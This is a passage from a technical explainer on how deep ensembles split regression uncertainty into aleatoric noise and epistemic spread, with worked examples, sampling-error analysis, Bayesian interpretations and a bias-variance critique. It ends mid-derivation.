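# Separating noise from model uncertainty in regression by the spread of independently trained models

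## Two kinds of uncertainty and how an ensemble of regression models separates them

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that are trained separately for the same task and used together. In regression, the task of predicting a number, the average of the members' predictions is the forecast, and the differences between them indicate how far to trust it. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over a network's weights and are usually harder to implement and slower to train.

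Ten years later, the method is still used in much the same form. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) describes five networks that forecast the course of a patient's illness, and *CAAL* (2026) describes an ensemble for regression on atmospheric data. Both use the ensemble to divide a forecast's uncertainty into a part that comes from noise in the outcome and a part that comes from what the model has not learned.

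### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so it remains even when the true relation between inputs and outcome is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that relation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study will let them predict the toss of a fair coin with more than 50 per cent accuracy.

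The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two notions of probability, as a stable frequency of events and as a degree of belief. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) defined aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model that enough data would remove. Later work on deep learning often cites these definitions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the division is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the recorded inputs.

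Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of a forecast's uncertainty matters when there is a choice to refuse a decision, delay it or collect more information first. It may not matter to someone who has to act at once. Active learning is the standard case of collecting more information. An algorithm picks the examples whose measured outcomes would be most useful. Repeated measurements are a poor use of money where the outcome is merely noisy, so the algorithm needs a way to distinguish noise from model uncertainty. *CAAL* uses its ensemble to do this.

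### Noise in a regression problem

Suppose that an outcome y depends on an input x as follows:

y = f(x) + ε

Here f is the unknown true relation, and ε is random noise with mean zero. The input x may be a single number or a long list of measurements. The variance of the noise, written σ²(x), may depend on the input. Noise is homoscedastic if its variance is the same for every input, and heteroscedastic otherwise. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give laser range finders as an example of heteroscedastic noise, because their measurement error usually grows in proportion to the distance of the object.

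Let μ(x) be a model's prediction. The expected squared gap between this prediction and a new outcome at the same input has two terms:

E[(y − μ(x))²] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

There is no cross term because the noise averages to zero. The term σ²(x) is the aleatoric part, and it stays the same however good the model becomes. The term (f(x) − μ(x))² is zero for a model that has learned f exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the gap between f(x) and μ(x). Computing this gap would require knowing f, so a user has to estimate its likely size indirectly. The noise variance is easier to estimate because every training example contains a fresh draw of the noise.

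### A network with two outputs

An ordinary regression network outputs only a predicted value, and training reduces its mean squared error on the training data. The network does not indicate how far the outcome is likely to fall from the prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore followed earlier work in using a network with two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). In *CAAL*, for instance, a shared stack of layers turns the input into features that both outputs use.

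Training treats each observed outcome as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with the predicted mean and variance. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that this Gaussian gives to the observed outcome, or the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For one training example it is

L = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant

and training minimises its sum over all the examples.

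The network learns the variance without labels for it, because the two terms of the loss change in opposite directions as σ² grows. A larger σ² shrinks the penalty for a wrong mean but raises the logarithm. Suppose the predicted mean is off by 2 on some example, so the squared error is 4. Leaving out the constant, the loss is 2.00 if the predicted variance is 1, 1.19 if it is 4, and 1.51 if it is 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. A single example gives almost no information about the variance of the noise, but a smooth network gives nearly the same σ²(x) to many examples with similar inputs, and the value that minimises their combined loss is their average squared error. That average matches the variance of the noise as long as μ(x) is close to f(x), which is not guaranteed.

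Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also favored this loss because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast distribution scores better on average than the true one. A network therefore cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or understating the noise. The variance must be positive, so in the 2016 paper they passed the second output through a function that is always above zero and added a tiny minimum, such as one millionth.

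The Gaussian shape is a convenience, because everything below needs only a mean and a variance from each member. The Alzheimer's forecasting model instead uses a mixture of several Gaussians, which can represent distributions that are lopsided or have more than one peak, and calculates a single variance from the mixture.

### What a seed changes and what stays fixed

Training a neural network involves random choices. The training program draws the starting weights at random and feeds the network the training examples in small batches, in a shuffled order. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Two runs with the same seed on the same machine should in principle produce the same network. Changing the seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the trained network ends up with different weights.

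All members share the same training examples, network design, loss and settings such as the learning rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also considered varying the data through bagging, an older technique that trains each member on a random resample of the training set, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the original. Such a resample contains on average about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. Bagging made performance worse in their experiments, while random starting weights and random shuffling were enough to get good results. They trained every member on the full data and recommended five members as a default.

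Members with different seeds usually reach about the same loss, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, so there is seldom a reason to prefer one. They are still different functions, so their predictions for a new input can differ.

Building an ensemble takes very little code. *Deep Ensemble*, a tutorial for the software library Lightning UQ Box, trains five networks, each from new starting weights, and saves them. Each network has two hidden layers of 50 units and two outputs, and trains for 150 passes through the data. The tutorial leaves out adversarial training, an optional step in the 2016 recipe that adds slightly altered copies of the training examples to smooth the predictions.

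### Splitting the total variance

For an input x, each member m of a trained ensemble of M models predicts a mean μₘ(x) and a variance σₘ²(x). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combine these predictions as an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians. Drawing an outcome y from the mixture means picking one of the M members with equal probability, then drawing y from that member's Gaussian. The mean of y is the average of the members' means, written μ̄(x).

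The variance follows in three steps. For any random quantity, the variance is the average of its square minus the square of its average. If the lottery has picked member m, the average of y² is σₘ² + μₘ². Averaging over all members and subtracting μ̄² then gives

Var(y) = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + [(1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ̄²]

The expression in square brackets is once more an average of squares minus the square of an average, this time for the members' means. It is therefore their variance, and the formula becomes

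Var(y) = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The total variance equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of the members' means. This is an instance of the law of total variance, which applies to any quantity that arises in two stages. The average of the variances is the noise estimate, which users of the method read as aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the means is the spread, which they read as epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg present this split as the standard one for regression, and *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* labels the two terms the same way.

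Leaving out either term gives a poor estimate of the uncertainty. Before 2016, a common shortcut was to train several single-output networks on squared error and use the variance of their predictions as the whole uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 20 training points, generated from y = x³ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, and it gave visibly worse uncertainty than networks that learned to predict a variance as well. An ensemble of single-output networks has a spread but no noise estimate, so where its members agree, its estimated uncertainty is almost zero, however noisy the outcome. A single two-output network estimates the noise but has no spread with which to measure model uncertainty.

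### A worked example with five members

Suppose that five members give the following predictions for two inputs, A and B.

| | Mean at A | Variance at A | Mean at B | Variance at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10.2 | 4.0 | 7 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 12 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 9 | 1 |
| Member 4 | 9.9 | 4.1 | 14 | 1 |
| Member 5 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 8 | 1 |

At input A, the five variances average 4.0, which is the noise estimate. The means average 10.1 and differ from that average by 0.1, −0.3, 0.4, −0.2 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 0.30, and dividing by five gives a spread of 0.06. Adding the noise estimate and the spread gives a total variance of 4.06, or a standard deviation of about 2.0.

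At input B the noise estimate is 1. The five means average 10, and their deviations from it are −3, 2, −1, 4 and −2. The squared deviations add up to 34, so the spread is 34/5 = 6.8. Adding the noise estimate gives a total variance of 7.8, or a standard deviation of about 2.8.

The two forecasts have rather similar totals, at 10.1 give or take 2.0 and 10 give or take 2.8, but they differ greatly in how much of the variance comes from disagreement between the models. The Alzheimer's study reports this share as the epistemic fraction, which is the spread divided by the total variance. Here the fraction is about 1.5 per cent at A and 87 per cent at B.

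On the usual interpretation, the user would conclude that the networks have learned the relation well at A and that the outcome there is variable. More training examples of the same kind would hardly narrow the forecast, so the user can accept a standard deviation of 2 or look for another input that explains part of the variation. At B, the user would conclude that the outcome itself is fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of only 1, but that the networks have not learned its mean well. The sensible response is to collect more examples near B, or to withhold the forecast and ask an expert.

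The example also shows the risk of relying on one network. With only member 1, a user would expect the outcome at B to fall between about 5 and 9 with 95 per cent probability, whereas with only member 4 the range would be about 12 to 16. These ranges do not overlap, and a user could not detect the disagreement from either network alone.

### How rough a spread from few members is

Five members are a small sample, and another five seeds would give different predictions and a different spread. The quantity of interest is presumably the variance over all the seeds one might have used. Dividing by M gives the exact variance of the mixture of these five Gaussians, and both Gillis and Trappenberg and Lightning UQ Box compute the spread this way. But the spread computed this way is, on average, only (M − 1)/M times the variance over all seeds. Dividing by M − 1 instead removes this bias and changes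 the spreads in the example to 0.075 and 8.5.

The random error of the estimate is a bigger problem. Weather forecasters also work with ensembles, and Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, set out what a limited number of members does to an estimated variance. If the members are independent draws from a distribution with variance v and fourth central moment μ₄ (the average fourth power of the distance from the mean), the variance s² that one computes from M members, with M − 1 as the divisor, itself varies from sample to sample, with a variance of

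Var(s²) = (1/M) [μ₄ − v² (M − 3)/(M − 1)]

For a Gaussian distribution, μ₄ equals 3v², and the expression simplifies to 2v²/(M − 1). The standard error of the estimate, as a share of the true variance v, is then the square root of 2/(M − 1). This is 71 per cent for five members, 47 per cent for ten, 20 per cent for 51 and 10 per cent for 201. If the predictions have heavier tails than a Gaussian, μ₄ is larger, and so is the standard error.

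A standard error of 71 per cent is hard to interpret because a variance cannot be negative and its sampling distribution is skewed, so the exact distribution is more informative. For Gaussian draws, the sum of squared differences divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the variance over all seeds of about 3 to 70 at input B and about 0.03 to 0.6 at input A. The difference between A and B is still clear, because the top of A's interval is far below the bottom of B's. Smaller differences would not be clear, since two independent samples of five from distributions with the same variance give variance estimates that differ by a factor of more than nine about one time in twenty. (The samples at A and B are not strictly independent, since the same five networks produced both.) The noise estimate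 varies much less from seed to seed. At A, the average of the five noise variances has a standard error of about 0.13, or 3 per cent.

*Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) notes that applications often take uncertainties from the standard deviation of fewer than ten values, and shows that this can make a sound method appear to fail a natural check on its stated uncertainties. The check divides each error by its stated standard deviation and tests whether the ratios have a variance of 1. When the standard deviation comes from n draws, and the errors and the draws follow the same normal distribution, the variance of the ratios is (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 2 for five draws and about 1.3 for ten.

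Spaeth and Roberts describe a related problem with ranking inputs by their spread. Inputs rank high partly because their true variance is high and partly because chance pushed the estimate up, so their errors are smaller than the spread suggests, while errors at the bottom of the ranking are larger. To isolate this effect, the researchers simulated 200,000 forecasts in which the members and the outcome came from the same distribution, so the forecasts had no flaws of their own. With an unlimited number of members, each extra unit of ensemble variance should go with one extra unit of squared error. In one of their settings, their formula gives an increase of about 0.24 units for 11 members and 0.89 for 250. The members of a weather ensemble are possible outcomes, while the spread of a deep ensemble comes from predicted means, but a small sample affects an estimated variance in the same way.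 The effect matters less when the true variances differ greatly between inputs, as they seem to do between A and B.

Averaging over many inputs also helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) examined how many trained networks an AI weather model needs to represent the ensemble spread adequately. It sampled repeatedly from 34 trained networks and computed the spread of their five-day forecasts, averaged over the whole globe and 52 starting dates. The spread levelled off at about 29 networks. A user who reads the spread at a single input doesn't have this averaging, and many users have only five networks, mainly because each additional network requires another full training run and must also be run for each forecast.

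### The question in dispute

More members would remove the roughness but would not settle what the spread estimates. The law of total variance is arithmetic that holds for any set of means and variances, including those of five networks that all make the same mistake and so have a spread of zero. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are an interpretation that users add to it. The aleatoric label has an obvious basis, since the loss fits the variance output to the scatter of real outcomes. Training does not fit the spread to anything, and the procedure never compares the members' disagreement with the distance between their predictions and f(x).

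The ensemble members differ only in their seeds. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, an early draft that they later replaced with a fuller treatment, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) trace epistemic uncertainty to the limits of the type of model, which examples happened to be in the training set, and the randomness of the training procedure. A new seed changes only the training procedure's random choices. But these choices may matter most where the data constrain the networks least, in which case the networks' disagreement would also carry information about the data. So when five networks trained on the same examples predict 7, 12, 9, 14 and 8 for the same input, it is unclear which of these sources their variance of 6.8 reflects.

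## The view that the spread measures what the models do not know

On the standard interpretation, five networks give different predictions for an input because the training data do not determine the prediction there. Where examples are plentiful, a network whose predictions were far from the observed outcomes would have a high loss, so training brings all five to similar predictions. Where examples are scarce, many different curves fit the data equally well, and each network learns one of them. The variance of their predictions then indicates how loosely the data constrain the prediction.

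*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks that predict the results of simulated car crashes. It states that networks with different starting weights reach different regions of low loss, so their disagreement "reflects genuine ambiguity in what the training data can determine".

### The experiments of 2016

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly argued that an ensemble captures model uncertainty by averaging over several models that are consistent with the training data. They fitted networks to 20 noisy points from the toy curve y = x³ and drew a band of three standard deviations around the prediction. The band was better with five two-output networks than with one, especially far from the training points, where the data did not constrain the networks to agree.

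They then compared the method with two approximate Bayesian methods on ten standard regression datasets. Probabilistic backpropagation learns a distribution over the weights. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of a single network for each prediction and treats the variation between predictions as uncertainty. The ensemble had five networks, each with one hidden layer of 50 units (100 on the two largest datasets), trained for 40 passes through the data. Most results are averages over 20 random divisions into training and test data. The score is the average negative log-likelihood of the test outcomes, so lower is better. The table gives the scores for seven of the datasets and includes a single two-output network.

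| Dataset | Probabilistic backpropagation | Monte Carlo dropout | One two-output network | Five two-output networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 2.04 | 1.99 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.73 | −3.80 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
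| Protein | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

The ensemble had the best score on eight of the ten datasets, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. On the energy data it scored 0.61 better than dropout, which means it gave the test outcomes about 1.8 times the probability density that dropout did, on geometric average. Its mean predictions were sometimes less accurate than those of the other methods, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed to training on the likelihood instead of the squared error.

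A single two-output network already beat both rival methods on several datasets, so much of the advantage came from learning the noise. Adding four more networks improved the score by 0.23 on the energy data and by 0.04 on the protein data. The typical error of the mean prediction hardly changed between one network and five (2.11 and 2.09 on the energy data), so the improvement probably came from a better estimate of the variance. This supports the standard interpretation only indirectly, because the score depends on the total variance rather than on the spread alone.

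Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the spread on its own in one experiment, with five single-output networks on a dataset of songs and their release years. Intervals that should have held 80 per cent of the test outcomes held only 20 per cent. This does not refute the standard interpretation, because under it the spread is not supposed to include the noise in the outcome. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether the spread was the right size for the error of the mean.

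### Different seeds lead to different solutions

This interpretation requires that networks trained from different seeds learn different functions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this with image classifiers, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They found that the weights of two networks with different seeds were almost orthogonal, no more alike than two random lists of numbers. This is weak evidence that the functions differ, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. They therefore also measured the share of images that two networks labelled differently.

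Snapshots of one network at different stages of training mostly agreed, while networks trained from different seeds disagreed far more often despite reaching similar accuracy. Fort and colleagues also made variants of a single trained network, for instance by using dropout or adding Gaussian noise to its weights, and the variants' predictions stayed close to the original network's. At a given level of accuracy, separately trained networks were more diverse than these variants, and the difference was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

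This could explain why ensembles outperform many Bayesian neural networks, whose usual approximations cover only the area around one solution. It also shows that training with a few different seeds can produce several of the functions consistent with the data, but not that these functions appear in the right proportions, which an accurate variance would require. Disagreement about labels is also only a rough analogue of the spread in regression.

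### Members as draws from a posterior

Bayesian statistics defines the right proportions. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before seeing any data. It multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the likelihood of the data under those weights, then rescales the result to get the posterior distribution. Each set of weights gives a mean prediction at x, and the posterior variance is the variance of these predictions under the posterior. If the members of an ensemble were independent draws from the posterior, their spread would estimate this variance, subject only to the sampling error of a small ensemble.

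Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging. The data typically leave a modern network underspecified, so many different settings of the weights give good solutions. The Bayesian average is taken over all of these settings, and an ensemble approximates it by averaging over several.

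*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) sets out the assumptions that make an ensemble for regression an approximate Bayesian method. If the training loss includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights, it equals, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Each trained network therefore sits at a local peak of the posterior. If we replace the posterior with equal spikes of probability at the M peaks found in training, the Bayesian prediction is the usual mixture of M Gaussians, and its variance is the sum of the noise estimate and the spread.

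Hoffmann and Elster call this approximation crude. Its spikes have no width, so it leaves out the probability that the true posterior gives to the weights around each peak. They point out that this omission may have little effect on the total variance if most of that variance is noise, but may still make the epistemic part much too small. To correct this, they give the last layer's weights a Gaussian distribution around their trained values, which adds a positive term to the spread.

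*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) compares deep ensembles of image classifiers with a nearly exact posterior, sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that requires a great deal of computation. On CIFAR-10, the ensembles' predictions were closer to the posterior's than were those of two faster sampling methods that count as properly Bayesian. The ensembles were also more confident than the posterior, as one would expect if they leave out its width around each peak.

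However, adding the width back does not always help. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares plain ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks. Once the ensembles were large enough, the plain ones generally did as well or better on data like the training data. The Bayesian ensembles did better on unfamiliar data, but this came with worse performance on familiar data.

### A linear model in which the spread is exactly right

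An ordinary ensemble matches the posterior exactly in one simple setting. The prediction is f(x) = x·w, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The model is overparameterized, with more weights than training examples, and the outcomes contain no noise. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly.

Gradient descent reduces the squared error in small steps. With a learning rate η, each step changes the weights by

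Δw = −η Σ (xᵢ·w − yᵢ) xᵢ

where the sum runs over the training examples. Every step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs xᵢ. The weights therefore never move in a direction perpendicular to all of these inputs.

Let P be the projection onto those perpendicular directions, so that Px is the part of an input x that the data leave undetermined. Training moves the rest of the weight vector to the only value that fits the data, which is the same for every seed. The perpendicular part keeps its starting value Pw₀. The trained prediction is therefore

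f(x) = m(x) + (Px)·w₀

where m(x) is the same for all members. If each starting weight is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and variance α², the variance over seeds is

spread = α² ‖Px‖²

The spread at x is the starting variance times the squared length of the undetermined part of x. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this formula and checks it by simulation. With 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members, the formula's median error was 1.9 per cent.

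Now consider the Bayesian calculation with a Gaussian prior that gives every weight mean zero and variance τ². Noise-free data fix the part of the weight vector that lies along the training inputs and contain no information about the perpendicular part, which keeps its prior distribution. The posterior variance at x is therefore τ²‖Px‖². It equals the spread if α = τ, or in other words if the starting weights are draws from the prior. (Young's purpose is to criticise the standard interpretation, since nothing in ordinary training ensures that the two scales agree.)

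In a simple example with two weights and one training point, the input is (1, 0) and the outcome is 2. The prediction for this input is w₁, so gradient descent moves w₁ to 2 from any starting value and leaves w₂ unchanged. Suppose five members start with w₂ equal to 0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 1.1 and −0.7, drawn from a distribution with variance 1.

At (1, 0), all five members predict 2 and the spread is zero. At (1, 1), the prediction is 2 + w₂, so the members predict 2.5, 0.8, 2.3, 3.1 and 1.3. Their variance is about 0.7. Over all seeds it would be 1, the starting variance of the second weight. A Bayesian with a prior variance of 1 would reach the same conclusion, because they would be certain that w₁ is 2 and would have learned nothing about w₂.

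The spread here depends on more than distance from the data. At (3, 0), far from the training point, every member predicts 6, and the model's assumption of linearity justifies their agreement. At (1, 0.1), very near the training point, the variance over seeds is already 0.01. A second training example at (0, 1) would fix w₂ and reduce the spread to zero everywhere. In this model, then, enough data remove the spread, as Kendall and Gal require of epistemic uncertainty.

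### Noisy data and randomized prior functions

The match fails when the outcomes contain noise. Suppose the outcome of 2 includes noise with a variance of 1, and the prior variance of each weight is also 1. The Bayesian posterior for w₁ then has a mean of 1, halfway between the prior mean and the observation, and a variance of ½. The ordinary members still fit the noisy value of 2 exactly, so their spread at (1, 0) is zero even though w₁ is still uncertain.

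Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how to restore the match in a linear model. Each member receives its own copy of the training outcomes, ỹᵢ, with fresh noise of variance σ² added to them. It also receives its own draw w̃ from the prior. Training then minimises

Σ (ỹᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + (σ²/τ²) ‖w − w̃‖²

so the member fits the perturbed outcomes while staying near its own prior draw. The resulting weights are an exact draw from the posterior.

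In the two-weight example, the minimum lies at w₁ = (ỹ + w̃₁)/2 and w₂ = w̃₂. The perturbed outcome has mean 2 and variance 1, and each prior draw has mean 0 and variance 1. Across members, w₁ therefore has mean 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = ½, matching its posterior. The spread at (1, 1) is ½ + 1 = 1.5, which equals the posterior variance there.

Both sources of randomness are necessary. Without the perturbed outcomes, the variance of w₁ would be only ¼. If every member were pulled towards zero instead of towards a prior draw, the variance of w₁ would again be ¼ and that of w₂ would be zero, so every member would have the same w₂ even though the data contain no information about it.

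The idea is older than its use in deep learning. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) calls it "sample-then-optimise" and credits it to Papandreou and Yuille (2010).

For neural networks, Osband and colleagues preferred a variant that is equivalent in the linear case. Each member's prediction is the sum of two networks' outputs. One network has fixed random weights and serves as the member's prior function. The other trains until the sum fits the perturbed data. Near the training data, the trainable network compensates for the random one, so the members roughly agree. Elsewhere, the data don't force it to compensate, and the different prior functions make the members' predictions differ. The starting weights of the trainable network no longer have to serve as a prior too. With a nonlinear network, though, the result is no longer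 an exact draw from the posterior.

Osband and colleagues tested the method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In one family of tasks, the only worthwhile reward lay at the end of a long series of moves that each carried a small penalty. The number of attempts that random exploration needs to reach such a reward grows exponentially with the length of the series. They compared ensembles of 20 networks on series of up to 60 moves, and only the ensembles with added prior functions still learned to reach the reward in the large tasks. Networks without prior functions can learn from a history of zero rewards to predict zero everywhere, including in situations absent from their data. This is a problem for the simple intuition, because members that are free to disagree may still generalise in the same way. The experiments measured success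 at exploration and did not test whether the spread had the right size.

### Where ordinary ensembles depart from the posterior

An ordinary deep ensemble has neither perturbed outcomes nor separate prior functions, and its networks are not linear in their weights. But the weights of very wide networks change so little during training that the networks' predictions are almost linear in them, so theorists can calculate what an ensemble converges to.

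*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) credits earlier work by Lee and colleagues with observing that even infinitely wide networks, trained in the ordinary way on squared error, are not draws from a posterior. Let K(x, x′) be the covariance of the untrained networks' predictions at x and x′. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) determines how much fitting an example at x′ changes the prediction at x. The ensemble matches a posterior only if K and Θ are proportional. They are proportional in the linear model, where both are multiples of x·x′. In a wide network, K equals only the last layer's contribution to Θ, so when all layers train, the starting predictions vary too little to match Θ.

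He et al. proposed adding a fixed random function to each member to supply exactly the missing variance. In the limit of infinite width, and with noise-free outcomes, each member is then a draw from a posterior whose prior covariance is Θ. The modified ensemble has the same average prediction as an ordinary one, and its variance is at least as large at every input. An ordinary ensemble can therefore be overconfident relative to this posterior, but never underconfident.

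In a small experiment, He and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on 20 points in two clusters, generated from y = x sin(x) with a little noise. The variance of their modified ensemble matched that of the calculated posterior. The ordinary ensemble was more confident than the posterior, and overconfident away from the clusters. They caution that more variance is not always better, because the assumptions behind the posterior are never quite true in practice.

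The linear derivation also requires that the scale of the starting weights match the prior and that training continue until the fit is perfect. Young mentions that, in practice, users tune this scale and often stop training early. At most, then, one can defend the standard interpretation as saying that the spread approximates a posterior variance well enough to be useful.

### How recent surveys rate the method

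Surveys mostly support this claim of usefulness. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for uncertainty in deep learning, citing benchmarks in which ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods. They give ensembles the highest rating both for calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual results) and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. That rating is partly true by definition, since deep ensembles are one of the two reference points for their scale. They note that the advantage shrinks once the individual members are properly calibrated. Most of their evidence comes from classification.

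*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) likewise places ensembles among the top methods, but reports criticism of their weak theoretical foundations and heavy memory use. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which presents a competing method, describes ensembles as a long-standing strong baseline. It objects that the members' disagreement comes from random starting weights, and that even a more elaborate treatment of their predictions still depends on this variation.

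## The view that the spread captures only part of what the models do not know

In the standard interpretation, the spread is judged by how closely it matches a posterior variance. But a posterior describes only the uncertainty among the functions that a given model and prior allow, and users mainly want to know how far the prediction is from the truth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, compare the spread with that distance. They agree that the spread measures a real component of epistemic uncertainty, but argue that it omits other components that may be larger, and that part of what it omits ends up in the noise estimate.

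### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

The 2025 paper distinguished four sources of epistemic uncertainty, and a February 2026 revision split one of them in two, making five. Suppose an engineer wants to predict a car's braking distance from its speed and has measurements from 100 test stops.

Approximation error is the gap between the true relation and the best function the chosen type of model can represent. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a straight line will be wrong at some speeds however many stops the engineer measures.

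Estimation bias is the gap between that best function and what the training procedure produces on average from limited data. A neural network can represent the curve, but training usually includes regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights or early stopping, to keep the network from fitting the noise. Regularisation can also flatten real bends in the curve, which makes the predictions wrong in the same direction for most sets of 100 stops.

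Data variance arises because another 100 stops on the same track would give slightly different measurements, and so a different curve. Seed variance comes from the random choices in training on a single set of measurements. Jiménez and colleagues took this distinction from Huang and colleagues. The remaining source is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use. It would matter here if the engineer tested the car on a dry road and drivers used the model in the rain.

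Approximation error and estimation bias together make up the bias, which is the gap between the truth and the average prediction across all seeds and training sets.

### Noise, bias and variance

The expected squared error of one trained model at an input is, as before, σ² + (f − μ)². The prediction depends on the training set D and the seed s. Let a be its average over all seeds and all training sets of the same size. Writing f − μ as (f − a) + (a − μ) and squaring it gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because μ equals a on average, which leaves

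E[(y − μ)²] = σ² + (f − a)² + Var(μ)

The three terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance of the prediction. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit this decomposition to Geman and colleagues (1992). Jiménez and colleagues then apply the law of total variance to the last term:

Var(μ) = E_D[Var_s(μ)] + Var_D(E_s[μ])

The seed variance, E_D[Var_s(μ)], is the variance of the predictions over seeds for each training set, averaged over training sets. To get the data variance, Var_D(E_s[μ]), one first averages the predictions over seeds for each training set, then takes the variance of these averages over training sets. The formula assumes that f stays the same after training and has no term for distribution shift.

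In a hypothetical example, the true value is 13 and only three training sets are possible. Five models trained on the first set make the same predictions as for input A in the earlier example (10.2, 9.8, 10.5, 9.9 and 10.1).

| | Average prediction over seeds | Variance over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Training set 1 | 10.1 | 0.06 |
| Training set 2 | 11.0 | 0.08 |
| Training set 3 | 9.5 | 0.04 |

The seed variance is the average of the last column, 0.06. The three average predictions have a mean of 10.2, and their variance, 0.38, is the data variance. The bias is 10.2 − 13 = −2.8, and its square is 7.84. Apart from the noise, the expected squared error of a single network is 7.84 + 0.38 + 0.06 = 8.28.

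A user has only one training set. If it is the first, the spread is 0.06, less than one per cent of 8.28. Training a thousand members would estimate the variance over seeds on this training set more precisely, but would give no information about the 0.38 or the 7.84. The spread of an ordinary deep ensemble therefore estimates only the seed variance. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) likewise states that the epistemic uncertainty within a deep ensemble comes only from the randomness of training.

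Regularisation can reduce the spread while increasing the error. Jiménez and colleagues point out that regularisation lowers the variance of the predictions and raises the bias. A penalty so strong that every network predicts the same constant would reduce the spread to zero.

This analysis is compatible with the linear model in which the spread equalled the posterior variance. In the two-weight example, the training data fixed the first weight at 2 but gave no information about the second. Suppose that every possible training set has this limitation and that the starting weights have mean zero and variance 1. The average prediction at (1, 1) is then 2, the data variance is zero and the seed variance is 1. If the true second weight is 3, the true value at (1, 1) is 5 and the squared bias is 9, nine times the spread. If the true second weight were instead drawn from the same distribution as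 the starting weights, the squared bias would be 1 on average, equal to the spread. The spread doesn't include the bias in either case, but it can still predict the bias's typical size if the true function resembles a randomly initialised network. A Bayesian who uses the starting distribution as a prior assumes this resemblance.

### A lower bound on the average member's error

The spread does set a limit on how accurate the members can be. Split each member's error into its distance from the ensemble mean μ̄ and the ensemble mean's distance from the truth:

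μₘ − f = (μₘ − μ̄) + (μ̄ − f)

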